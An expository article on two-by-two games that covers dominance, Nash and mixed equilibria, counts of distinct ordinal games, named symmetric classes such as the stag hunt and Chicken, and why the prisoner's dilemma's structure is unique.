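# Two-by-two games: the distinct classes, and why the prisoner's dilemma became the central one

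## Payoff tables, dominance and equilibrium

A two-by-two game is a model of a situation in which two parties each choose between two actions, and the result for each depends on both choices. Such games are part of game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and biologists use them to describe price wars, arms races, the grazing of common land and fights between animals over food. They are also called bimatrix games, because writing one down takes two matrices of numbers, one for each player. The numbers can be anything, so there are infinitely many two-by-two games, but they fall into a limited number of classes. The best known by far is the prisoner's dilemma. Telling the classes apart takes a handful of definitions, most of which the mathematicians John von Neumann and John Nash and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked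 out between the 1920s and 1951.

### Reading the table

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, introduce the notation with a table that has no story attached to it:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 7 | −2, 0 |

The two players are Row, who chooses Top or Bottom, and Column, who chooses Left or Right. Each cell of the table gives the payoffs for one of the four possible outcomes, with Row's first and Column's second. For example, if Row chooses Bottom and Column chooses Left, Row gets 3 and Column gets 7.

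The players choose simultaneously, meaning that neither knows the other's choice when making her own (Osborne 2000, *An Introduction to Game Theory*). They could move a week apart and the table would still fit. They also cannot make binding agreements, which is what game theorists mean when they call a game non-cooperative. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, ruled out all communication, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* requires only that nobody can enforce the players' choices. Under that definition, Row and Column may talk beforehand, as long as nothing holds them to what they promise.

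A payoff is a number that records how a player ranks an outcome, not an amount of money. Outcomes she likes better get higher numbers, and the theory doesn't limit what she may like, so she may care about the other player. Suppose the numbers in the table were dollars, and Row valued each dollar that went to Column at half a dollar of her own. Her payoff would then be 3 + 3.5 = 6.5 for Bottom and Left, and 5 for Top and Left. If she expected Left, she would choose Bottom, whereas a Row who cared only about her own dollars would choose Top. The same dollar amounts can therefore give different games, depending on what the players care about. Osborne points out that an experimenter who pays subjects according to a table tests both whether people play as the theory predicts and whether they care only about their own pay.

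### Dominance, best response and equilibrium

To find out whether Row has a dominant strategy, compare her payoffs one column at a time. If Column chooses Left, Top gives Row 5 and Bottom gives her 3. If Column chooses Right, Top gives her −1 and Bottom −2. Top is better in both columns, so Top **strictly dominates** Bottom: it gives Row more whatever Column does. (A common slip is to compare 5 with −1. Row does not get to choose between columns.)

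Column compares the second numbers one row at a time. If Row plays Top, Right gives Column 1 and Left gives 0. If Row plays Bottom, Left gives 7 and Right gives 0. Column has no dominant strategy because the better choice depends on what Row does. A **best response** is the strategy with the highest payoff given the other player's choice. Column's best response to Top is Right, and its best response to Bottom is Left.

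A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Put differently, each strategy is a best response to the other. In a two-by-two game one can simply check the four cells:

- Top and Left: Column gains by switching to Right (1 instead of 0).
- Bottom and Left: Row gains by switching to Top (5 instead of 3).
- Bottom and Right: both would gain by switching.
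- Top and Right: Row would fall from −1 to −2 and Column from 1 to 0, so neither switches.

Top and Right is the only equilibrium. Osborne has a quicker way to find equilibria, which also works for bigger tables. He stars each payoff that comes from a best response, and any cell with two stars is an equilibrium.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5∗, 0 | −1∗, 1∗ |
| **Bottom** | 3, 7∗ | −2, 0 |

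A strictly dominated strategy always does worse than some other strategy, so it is never a best response and cannot be part of an equilibrium. Crossing out Bottom therefore removes no equilibria, and it makes Column's choice clear.

The two ideas require different things of the players. Row needs to know only her own payoffs to see that Top is better, but Column must also know Row's payoffs and trust Row to act on them. Osborne says equilibrium in general requires that each player does the best she can given her beliefs about the other, and that those beliefs are correct. He justifies the second requirement by imagining people who have played the game many times against changing opponents and have learned what to expect. An equilibrium is then a steady state, a pattern that nobody has a reason to leave. The definition doesn't explain how players reach it, and people playing a game for the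 first time may not.

One strategy **weakly dominates** another if it is never worse and is better against at least one choice by the other player. Suppose the only change to the table is that Row's payoff for Bottom and Left rises from 3 to 5. Row now does equally well with Top and Bottom against Left, and still does better with Top against Right, so Top weakly dominates Bottom. A weakly dominated strategy can be part of an equilibrium. Bottom and Left, now worth 5 to Row and 7 to Column, becomes an equilibrium because Row gains nothing by moving to Top and Column would lose by moving to Right. Top and Right remains an equilibrium too.

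In the original table, the single equilibrium gives Row −1 and Column 1, while Bottom and Left would give them 3 and 7. An outcome is **Pareto-inferior** (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if some other outcome is better for both players, so this equilibrium is Pareto-inferior. This is possible because the definition of equilibrium considers only what one player can gain by changing alone, and moving from Top and Right to Bottom and Left requires both players to change. Row might promise to choose Bottom, but the players cannot make binding agreements, and if Column believed the promise and chose Left, Row would get 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it.

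A more cautious player might ignore what the other is likely to do and look only at the worst that can happen. The **maximin** choice is the strategy whose worst payoff is highest. Row's worst payoff is −1 with Top and −2 with Bottom, so her maximin choice is Top. (A strictly dominant strategy is always the maximin choice.) Column's worst payoff is 0 either way, so maximin doesn't favor either strategy. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) notes that such a tie can happen only when some of a player's payoffs are equal.

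### Mixed strategies, and when the size of a payoff matters

Everything so far concerns **pure** strategies, where a player settles on one option. Some tables have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Take the original table again and change Row's payoff for Bottom and Right from −2 to 0:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 5, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 7 | 0, 0 |

Row now prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right, and Column's preferences are unchanged. From Top and Left, Column moves to Right, then Row to Bottom, then Column to Left, then Row back to Top, so no cell is stable.

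A **mixed strategy** is a choice of probabilities, such as Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. A player is willing to randomise only if both options are worth the same to her on average, because the average payoff of a mixture lies between the average payoffs of the options in it. If Top were worth more than Bottom, she would do best to choose Top every time. This indifference condition gives the probabilities. Let Column choose Left with probability *q*. Row's expected payoffs are then

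- Top: 5*q* − 1(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 1
- Bottom: 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*

Row's expected payoffs from Top and Bottom are equal when Column chooses Left with probability *q* = 1/3. If Row chooses Top with probability *p*, Column expects 7(1 − *p*) from Left and *p* from Right, and these are equal when *p* = 7/8. So in the mixed equilibrium Row chooses Top seven times in eight and Column chooses Left one time in three. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise.

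Each player's probabilities depend on the other's payoffs. If Row's payoff for Top and Left rises from 5 to 8, Row still plays Top with probability 7/8, but Column now chooses Left only one time in six. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, warns against assuming that Row aims to keep Column indifferent. The probabilities are the ones at which neither player has a reason to change. The same equilibrium also describes a large population in which no one randomizes. Seven out of eight people who take Row's part always choose Top, and the rest always choose Bottom.

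Mixed strategies also force a decision about what the numbers mean. **Ordinal** payoffs tell us only which outcome a player prefers. **Cardinal** payoffs tell us by how much, in the sense of what risks she would accept to get one outcome instead of another. For dominance, best responses, pure equilibria, Pareto-inferior outcomes and maximin choices, order is enough. Following the method in *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives*, one can replace each player's lowest payoff by 1, the next lowest by 2 and so on, and the original table becomes:

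| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |

Top still dominates, Top and Right is still the only equilibrium, and both players still prefer Bottom and Left to it. But the same change to the table without a pure equilibrium alters the mixture. Column now chooses Left with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and Row chooses Top with probability 2/3 instead of 7/8, so the order of the outcomes does not determine how often players should choose each strategy.

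Osborne shows that multiplying all of a player's cardinal payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change her preferences over lotteries, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature. For the same reason, a payoff of 7 for Column is not "more" than a payoff of 5 for Row. Nash thought it unnecessary to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable at all, and the definition of a Pareto-inferior outcome needs no such comparison, since it compares each player's payoffs only with her own.

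Cardinal payoffs also rest on the assumption that people rank lotteries by expected payoff, which they do not always do. Many experimental subjects say they would take $2 million for certain over a lottery with a 10% chance of $10 million, an 89% chance of $2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $10 million to an 11% chance of $2 million. No set of payoffs fits both answers, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $2 million removed from each. These choices were hypothetical. Osborne reports that few choices conflict with expected payoffs when laboratories use smaller, real sums, so the assumption looks tolerable for most experiments on two-by-two games.

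### Zero-sum and symmetric games

A game is **zero-sum** if the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. Adding 10 to all of Row's payoffs would make every cell add up to 10 without changing either player's preferences, so what matters is that the players' interests are exactly opposed. No outcome of such a game is Pareto-inferior, because anything better for one player is worse for the other. The running example is **non-zero-sum** because, although Row and Column disagree about whether Top and Left is better than Bottom and Left, they agree that Bottom and Left is better than Top and Right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of two-person games centred on zero-sum games. Nash's equilibrium extended the analysis to non-zero-sum games, where individually sensible choices can leave both players worse off.

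Many of the best-known two-by-two games are also **symmetric**: they look the same from both players' seats. Each player has the same two strategies, and her payoff depends only on what she does and what the other does. Four numbers are then enough for the whole table. The letters below are the ones in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and they are standard:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
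|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R, R | S, T |
| **Defect** | T, S | P, P |

R is the "reward" for mutual cooperation and P the "punishment" for mutual defection. T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating against a defector.

Finding a dominant strategy now takes two comparisons. Against a cooperator, a player chooses between R and T; against a defector, between S and P. If T > R and P > S, defecting strictly dominates. If both inequalities are reversed, cooperating does. If one holds and the other is reversed, neither strategy dominates, and there is a mixed equilibrium in which both players cooperate with the same probability. The indifference condition gives that probability as

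(P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

The names "cooperate" and "defect" come from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which T > R > P > S. They fit that game because each player is better off if the other cooperates, but has a reason to defect. In other games they may be only labels. Osborne gives the example of two pedestrians walking towards each other. Each steps to the left or to the right, and they are better off if they both step to the same side. This is a symmetric game with R = P = 1 and S = T = 0. One could label "left" as cooperating and "right" as defecting, but stepping to the right is no less cooperative than stepping to the left.

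## How many different games there are, sorted by dominance

Calling "left" cooperation and "right" defection doesn't change the pedestrians' game, and neither does writing Bottom above Top in a payoff table. Tables that differ only in such ways describe the same game, so to count the different games, one has to count the tables and work out how many describe each game. The payoffs have to be ordinal, because there are infinitely many tables with cardinal payoffs.

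### From 576 tables to 78 games

We start with **strict** games, in which neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Row's ranks can fill the four cells in 4! = 24 ways, and for each of these Column's can also fill them in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 tables.

Swapping the two rows of a table only changes the order in which Row's options appear, and swapping the two columns does the same for Column's. Swapping the rows, the columns or both therefore gives three other tables that describe the same game. In a strict game these four tables all differ, because no rank appears twice among a player's payoffs, so the 576 tables fall into sets of four, giving 144 games.

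The count of 144 includes mirror images as separate games. For example, a game in which only Row has a dominant strategy is counted separately from the one in which only Column has one. Swapping the players turns each asymmetric game into another of the 144 and each symmetric game into itself. Twelve of the games are symmetric, because T, R, P and S can be ranked in 24 ways, and exchanging the labels "cooperate" and "defect" pairs off those rankings. The other 132 games form 66 mirror-image pairs, so if it doesn't matter which player is which, there are 66 + 12 = 78 games. Maurer (2025), in *A Game Theory Based Information and Decision Support System*, checks this by working backwards. Each asymmetric game accounts for eight tables and each symmetric game for four, which gives 66 × 8 + 12 × 4 = 576 tables.

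Ties make the count harder. If players can be indifferent between outcomes, each can rank the four outcomes in 75 ways: 24 without ties, 36 with one tied pair, 6 with two tied pairs, 8 with three outcomes tied, and 1 with all four tied. That gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 tables. Dividing by four no longer works, because a table with two identical rows stays the same when the rows swap. Burnside's lemma still gives the number of distinct games, which is the average number of tables that each rearrangement of rows and columns leaves unchanged.

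- Doing nothing leaves all 5,625 unchanged.
- Swapping rows, swapping columns, or swapping both leaves 9 unchanged in each case.
- Swapping the players leaves 75 unchanged, and so does swapping the players, rows and columns together.
- Swapping the players along with only the rows, or only the columns, leaves 3 unchanged in each case.

The first two lines give (5,625 + 27) / 4 = 1,413 games if the two players are not swapped. All eight rearrangements give (5,625 + 27 + 156) / 8 = 726. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) reports both totals, and Fraser and Kilgour generated all 726 games by computer for *Non-strict ordinal 2×2 games* (1986). The calculation above rules out the figure of 732 that Maurer gives, following a table adapted from a 1968 paper by Guyer and Hamburger.

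Only 78 of the 726 games are strict, and the other 648 contain at least one tie. Most of the literature nevertheless works with the 78 or the 144, partly because they are few enough to examine one by one. Three-by-three games are far too numerous for that. Bárány, Lee and Shubik, in *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, put the number of distinct ones at over 65 billion, counting games as the same if they differ only by swapping the players. If games that differ only in the order of their rows or columns are also counted as the same, about 1.8 billion remain.

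### Half the rankings give a player a dominant strategy

Row has a dominant strategy if Top is better than Bottom against both Left and Right, or worse against both. The two comparisons involve different cells, so the result of one does not affect the other, and each of the four combinations of results occurs in 6 of Row's 24 rankings. Top is dominant in 6 rankings and Bottom in another 6, so Row has a dominant strategy in 12 of the 24, and Column likewise has one in 12 of its 24.

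If each player ranks the four outcomes without ties, 12 of the 24 possible rankings give that player a dominant strategy. Both players therefore have a dominant strategy in 12 × 12 = 144 tables, exactly one player does in 2 × 12 × 12 = 288, and neither does in 144. Each game appears as four tables, because swapping the rows or columns doesn't change the game, so the numbers of games are 36, 72 and 36.

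If one player has a dominant strategy, the other has only one best response to it, because neither player's payoffs contain ties. All 36 + 72 = 108 games with at least one dominant strategy therefore have exactly one pure equilibrium.

In the remaining 36 games, each player's better choice depends on what the other does. Row prefers either Top against Left and Bottom against Right, or the reverse. Column prefers either Left against Top and Right against Bottom, or the reverse. If both players have the first pattern, Top-Left and Bottom-Right are equilibria. If both have the reverse, the other two cells are equilibria. If only one has the reverse, one player always gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium, as in the example in the previous section. These four combinations are equally common, so 18 games have two pure equilibria and 18 have none. *TMGBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues,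 2024) also groups the 144 games by whether they have no, one or two pure equilibria, to test how well language models can find them.

The 18 games with two equilibria divide again. If the equilibria are at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), 6 of Row's rankings fit, and by symmetry 3 of them favor (Top, Left) and 3 favor (Bottom, Right). Column's rankings split the same way, so the players agree on the better equilibrium in half of the combinations, which makes nine games, and disagree in the other nine. When they agree, the equilibrium they prefer is also the best outcome in the whole table for both. If they both prefer (Top, Left), for example, Row ranks it above (Bottom, Left) because it is an equilibrium. She also ranks it above (Bottom, Right), which she ranks above (Top, Right) because (Bottom, Right) is an equilibrium too.

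| Dominant strategies | Pure equilibria | Of the 576 tables | Of the 144 games | Of the 78 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 1 | 144 | 36 | 21 |
| One player | 1 | 288 | 72 | 36 |
| Neither; players agree on the better equilibrium | 2 | 36 | 9 | 6 |
| Neither; players disagree | 2 | 36 | 9 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 72 | 18 | 9 |

The last column counts mirror-image games as one. It has 57 games with one pure equilibrium and 12 with two, whereas Bárány and colleagues print 58 and 11. The prisoner's dilemma and three games in which only one player has a dominant strategy each have a single equilibrium that is Pareto-inferior, but Bárány and colleagues list only one such game.

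If every ranking were equally likely, a randomly filled table would be a prisoner's dilemma once in 144 tries. It would have a single, Pareto-inferior equilibrium 7 times in 144, or about 5% of the time. These frequencies don't measure how often people face such situations, because real payoffs aren't assigned at random. Bárány and colleagues warn that a class can be a negligible share of all tables and still be of considerable importance, because applications often depend on special structure. Their examples are games of pure opposition, games of pure coordination and games with ties.

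### The twelve symmetric games

Most of the games with familiar names are symmetric. The table lists all 12 symmetric games, each with the two rankings that describe it. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns the first ranking into the second by exchanging T with S and R with P. Together, the two columns contain each of the 24 possible rankings once.

| Usual name | Ranking | With the labels exchanged | Payoffs at the pure equilibria, as ranks |
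|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | S > P > R > T | 2, 2 |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | S > R > P > T | 3, 3 |
| Compromise | T > P > S > R | S > R > T > P | 3, 3 |
| Concord | R > T > S > P | P > S > T > R | 4, 4 |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | P > T > S > R | 4, 4 |
| Peace | R > S > P > T | P > T > R > S | 4, 4 |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | P > S > R > T | 4, 4 and 2, 2 |
| Assurance | R > P > T > S | P > R > S > T | 4, 4 and 3, 3 |
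| Coordination | R > P > S > T | P > R > T > S | 4, 4 and 3, 3 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | S > P > T > R | 4, 2 and 2, 4 |
| Battle (Leader, battle of the sexes) | T > S > R > P | S > T > P > R | 4, 3 and 3, 4 |
| Hero | S > T > R > P | T > S > P > R | 4, 3 and 3, 4 |

Both players have a dominant strategy in the first six games, and neither does in the last six. Of the first six, the prisoner's dilemma is the only one in which both players get their second-worst outcome by playing their dominant strategies.

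The names are less settled than the rankings. Some writers call Deadlock the anti-prisoner's dilemma and Compromise anti-Chicken, and "coordination game" often covers every game with two equilibria. As Marris and colleagues note, only a small subset of the ordinal games had established names until Bruns proposed a systematic scheme for all of them in 2015. The less familiar names in the table are his. For an asymmetric game, he fixes the orientation of the table so that Row's payoffs match those of one symmetric game and Column's match those of another, then combines the names of those two games.

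### Rapoport and Guyer's natural outcome

Sorting games by their number of dominant strategies and equilibria produces large classes. The 21 games in which both players have a dominant strategy include Harmony, where both players get what they want, and the prisoner's dilemma. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and social psychologist, and his colleague Melvin Guyer proposed a finer taxonomy of the 78 strict games. They asked how each game would probably turn out, and whether either player would then have both a reason to change that outcome and a way to do it.

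They called the place where it would end up the **natural outcome**. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* sets out the rule they used to find it:

1. If both players have a dominant strategy, both use it.
2. If only one player has a dominant strategy, she uses it and the other plays the best response.
3. If neither has one, and only one outcome in the table is Pareto-efficient (no other outcome is better for both players), that outcome is the natural one.
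4. Otherwise, both players make their maximin choice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first step gives mutual defection as the natural outcome. The stag hunt goes to the third step, which selects 4, 4 as the only Pareto-efficient outcome. Chicken goes to the fourth step, where both players cooperate and get 3, because a player who cooperates gets at least S, the second-worst payoff, while one who defects may get P, the worst. This is not an equilibrium, since either player could get 4 by defecting instead. The natural outcome is a guess about behavior and need not be stable.

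Rapoport and Guyer then called a player "satisfied" if she gets her best payoff at the natural outcome and "aggravated" if she does not. An aggravated player may be able to change the outcome by threat or by force. In both games below, the only equilibrium is Top and Left, where Row gets her best payoff and Column does not.

| Threat | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

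| Force | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In the first game Column can threaten to play Right, which would cut Row's payoff from 4 to 2. Row would do better to move to Bottom while Column stays at Left, which gives her 3 and Column 4. Carrying out the threat would not make Row move, because she still prefers Top when Column plays Right. In the second game the threat is useless, because moving to Bottom would leave Row with 1, less than the 2 she would get if Column carried it out. But Column can move to Right, and Row then prefers Bottom. Both players get 3, which is more than Column had before.

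Rapoport and Guyer looked only one move ahead. At 3, 3, Column would want to switch back to Left, and this reasoning could continue forever. Players who choose once and simultaneously also have no time for threats or forcing moves, so Rapoport and Guyer later applied these ideas to repeated games.

The ten categories follow from these distinctions. The numbers in the last column come from applying the rules to the 78 games.

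| Category | What defines it | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely stable (no conflict) | Both players get their best payoff | 21 |
| Stable | One equilibrium, one player satisfied; the other can neither threaten nor force | |
| Threat-vulnerable | One equilibrium; the aggravated player can threaten | |
| Force-vulnerable | One equilibrium; the aggravated player can force | |
| Unstable | One equilibrium; the aggravated player can do both | |
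| Strongly stable | One equilibrium, neither player satisfied, neither can threaten or force | |
| Strongly stable with deficient equilibrium | The same, but the equilibrium is Pareto-inferior | 1 |
| Two equilibria with equilibrium outcome | Two Pareto-efficient equilibria, one of them the natural outcome | 2 |
| Two equilibria without equilibrium outcome | Two Pareto-efficient equilibria, neither of them the natural outcome | 4 |
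| Cyclic | No pure equilibrium | 9 |

The five categories without a number share the remaining 41 games. The prisoner's dilemma is the only game in the "deficient equilibrium" category because neither player can get out of the bad outcome, mutual defection, by moving first. If both players are defecting and Row switches to cooperating, her payoff falls from 2 to 1 and Column's rises from 2 to 4, so Column has no reason to follow her or to fear a threat that she will switch. In the three other games with a single, Pareto-inferior equilibrium, the player with the dominant strategy can give it up, and the other player's best response then leaves both better off.

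The taxonomy is less convincing about the stag hunt. It puts the game with Harmony under "no conflict" because its natural outcome is 4, 4. But a player who cooperates in the stag hunt gets her worst payoff if the other defects, whereas in Harmony cooperating is better whatever the other does. The third step of the rule selects 4, 4 in the stag hunt by assuming that players who both want an outcome will trust each other to go for it.

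Rapoport and Guyer's rule also fails when there are ties, since a player may have two equally good maximin choices. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* extends it to all 726 games. The extended rule accepts weak dominance. If neither player has a unique maximin choice, each chooses the strategy with the highest possible payoff. Games that still have no natural outcome form an eleventh category. The prisoner's dilemma keeps its own category, which now also includes similar games with ties.

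### Robinson and Goforth's table of neighbors

*Topology of 2x2 Games* (Goforth and Robinson, 2005) defines a distance between games, which a list of categories does not provide. Two strict games are neighbors if swapping two adjacent ranks in one player's payoffs turns one game into the other. Each player has three such swaps (4 with 3, 3 with 2, and 2 with 1), so every game has six neighbors.

Their arrangement, which they call a periodic table, puts the 144 games in a 12 × 12 square of four blocks. The blocks differ in whether the players' best outcomes lie in the same cell, the same row, the same column, or diagonally opposite cells. Each block has 36 games, because there are six ways to place Row's other three ranks and six ways to place Column's. Swapping a player's top two ranks moves a game to another block, while swapping lower ranks keeps it in the same one. The 12 symmetric games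 lie along a diagonal, with mirror images on either side of it. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) points out that the arrangement also sorts games by their number of dominant strategies and equilibria, even though the rule for building it involves only swaps of ranks.

To get from one symmetric game to another, both players have to make the same swap. Starting from the prisoner's dilemma, the three possible swaps lead to three well-known games:

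| Game | Swap | Both cooperate | Only Column defects | Only Row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | none | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Stag hunt | top two (T and R) | 4, 4 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Deadlock | middle two (R and P) | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | lowest two (P and S) | 3, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A player no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator in the stag hunt, or against a defector in Chicken. Defecting is still dominant in Deadlock, but both players now prefer the result to mutual cooperation. Deadlock has the same four pairs of payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, with (3, 3) and (2, 2) swapped. Whether players face a dilemma therefore depends on which choices lead to which payoffs, as well as on the payoffs themselves. Bárány and colleagues sort the 78 games by their sets of payoff pairs and find only 24 sets.

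Each of these moves is really two steps on the grid, and the games halfway differ from one another. Suppose only Column's ranks change:

- **Top two swapped.** Row still defects, Column's best response is to defect, and both get 2. Mutual cooperation would give them 3 and 4, so the equilibrium is still Pareto-inferior although only Row has a dominant strategy.
- **Middle two swapped.** Both still have a reason to defect whatever the other does, and the payoffs are 2 and 3. Mutual cooperation would give 3 and 2, so the players no longer agree that it would be better.
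- **Lowest two swapped.** Row defects and Column cooperates, for payoffs of 4 and 2. No other outcome is better for both.

So of the prisoner's dilemma's six neighbors, only the first of these games and its mirror image still have a Pareto-inferior equilibrium.

Games with ties lie between the strict ones. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* describes a tie as half a swap. If R rises to equal T, the prisoner's dilemma is on the border with the stag hunt, and any further increase makes it a stag hunt. The grid measures distance only in ranks, so a prisoner's dilemma in which T is a cent above R occupies the same square as one in which T is a million dollars above R, although a much smaller change in payoffs would turn the first into a stag hunt.

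## The prisoner's dilemma: its structure and the argument for defecting

The prisoner's dilemma is any symmetric game in which T > R > P > S. That ranking is enough for the main argument about how to play it, but some of the disputes turn on the size of the payoffs. Writers often use T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

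The name comes from a story about two partners in crime whom the police question separately. In the version in Amadae's *Prisoners of Reason* (2015), if one prisoner confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves ten years. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. Staying silent is called cooperating, meaning with the partner, and confessing is called defecting.

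### Greed and fear

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives Row more whatever Column does, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for Column. Two players who follow this argument get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Row has two reasons to defect. The first, **greed**, is that T > R, so defecting against a cooperator earns her 2 more than cooperating. The second, **fear**, is that P > S, so defecting against a defector earns her 1 more. If Row thinks that Column will cooperate with probability *x*, defecting earns her on average 2*x* + 1(1 − *x*) = 1 + *x* more than cooperating. This is between 1 and 2 for any *x*, so defecting is better for her whatever she expects Column to do.

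Game theorists usually assume that both players are rational, that each knows this about the other, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for defecting is valid without any of these assumptions. A player should defect even if she is guaranteed that the other will cooperate.

Amadae describes several prisoners who reason differently. One would stay silent if she were sure her partner would too, and confesses only because she fears serving ten years alone. She feels fear but no greed, so she ranks R above T and has the preferences of a player in the stag hunt. Another stays silent to protect his partner and his honor. The usual reply is that his payoffs are not his years in prison, so he too is playing a different game.

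This can happen easily. Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and each player values a dollar for the other at *w* dollars of her own. Then T = 5, R = 3 + 3*w*, P = 1 + *w* and S = 5*w*. Fear disappears once *w* is above 1/4, and greed once it is above 2/3. Between those values the game is Chicken, and above 2/3 cooperating is dominant. According to van Basshuysen's *Book review* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Hausman considers matching real situations to payoff tables a central worry for game theory.

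Amadae thinks the problem is more basic, because payoffs attach to outcomes and so leave out motives such as keeping a promise regardless of the consequences. This is a reason to doubt that the table describes a particular person, but it doesn't show that someone the table does describe should cooperate.

### Why no other game has this structure

Dominant strategies are common, and so are games with a single equilibrium, but a dominant strategy seldom leads to an equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome. To see how seldom, take any strict game in which Top is Row's dominant strategy and Left is Column's best response to Top. The only pure equilibrium is then (Top, Left). Suppose some other cell is better for both players than (Top, Left).

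- It can't be Top and Right, because Column prefers Left when Row plays Top.
- It can't be Bottom and Left, because Row prefers Top when Column plays Left.
- So it has to be Bottom and Right, the cell diagonally opposite.

This fixes Row's whole ranking. She prefers Top and Right to Bottom and Right because Top is dominant. She prefers Bottom and Right to the equilibrium by assumption, and the equilibrium to Bottom and Left because Top is dominant. Her payoffs for these four cells are therefore 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, which is the ranking T > R > P > S, with Top as defecting.

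Column's ranking is only partly fixed. Column prefers Bottom and Right to the equilibrium, by assumption, and the equilibrium to Top and Right, because Left is the best response to Top. Nothing has been settled about Bottom and Left, which can take any of four places in the ranking:

| Column's rank for Bottom and Left | Payoffs at the equilibrium | Payoffs at Bottom and Right | Column's dominant strategy |
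|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | Left |
| Second best | 2, 2 | 3, 4 | None |
| Second worst | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | None |
| Worst | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | None |

In the top line both players have the ranking T > R > P > S, so the game is the prisoner's dilemma. The other three lines show one-sided dilemmas, in which Column would choose Right if Row chose Bottom, and chooses Left only because Row will choose Top. Because Column has to foresee Row's choice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such games "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemmas.

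In every strict game with exactly one pure equilibrium, at least one player has a dominant strategy, so the proof covers all such games. Each of the three one-sided dilemmas has a mirror image in which Column has the dominant strategy, which makes six games. The prisoner's dilemma is its own mirror image, so it adds one more, for a total of seven out of 144. It is the only one of the seven in which both players have a dominant strategy, and so the only one in which neither would cooperate even if she were sure the other would.

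### Ties, unequal stakes and the condition 2R > T + S

The proof assumes that neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. A tie can remove one of the two reasons to defect and leave the other. If T falls from 5 to 3, Row gets 3 against a cooperator whatever she does, so her only reason to defect is fear. If instead P falls from 1 to 0, she gets 0 against a defector whatever she does, so her only reason is greed. Defecting weakly dominates cooperating in both games, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak prisoner's dilemmas.

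Its entry also describes mutual defection as the only equilibrium of a weak prisoner's dilemma, but the definition of equilibrium allows others. When T = R, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by defecting. When P = S, any outcome in which one player cooperates and the other defects is also an equilibrium, because the cooperator would still get 0 by defecting. A tie therefore weakens the case for defecting, because a player who feels only fear gains nothing by defecting if she is certain that the other will cooperate.

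Defecting dominates for both players even when their stakes are unequal, as long as each ranks the outcomes T > R > P > S. Row could be playing for a few dollars and Column for thousands.

The condition 2R > T + S, which some writers add to the definition, does depend on the size of the payoffs. Rapoport, his colleague Albert Chammah and the political scientist Robert Axelrod all used it, and the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 satisfy it because 6 > 5. If T were 7, players who met repeatedly could take turns exploiting each other and average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. In a single game, they could get the same average by tossing a coin to decide who defects, if they could hold each other to the result.

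With T = 7 they could beat mutual cooperation even without a shared coin. If each cooperates independently with probability *p*, each expects

R*p*² + (T + S)*p*(1 − *p*) + P(1 − *p*)².

For T = 5 this equals 1 + 3*p* − *p*², which keeps rising until *p* = 1. For T = 7 it equals 1 + 5*p* − 3*p*², which peaks at about 3.08 when *p* = 5/6. In general, the slope at *p* = 1 is 2R − (T + S). If that is negative, two cooperators would both do better if each defected occasionally. (When the players' payoffs differ, the test is whether the product of their two values of T − R is greater than the product of their two values of R − S.)

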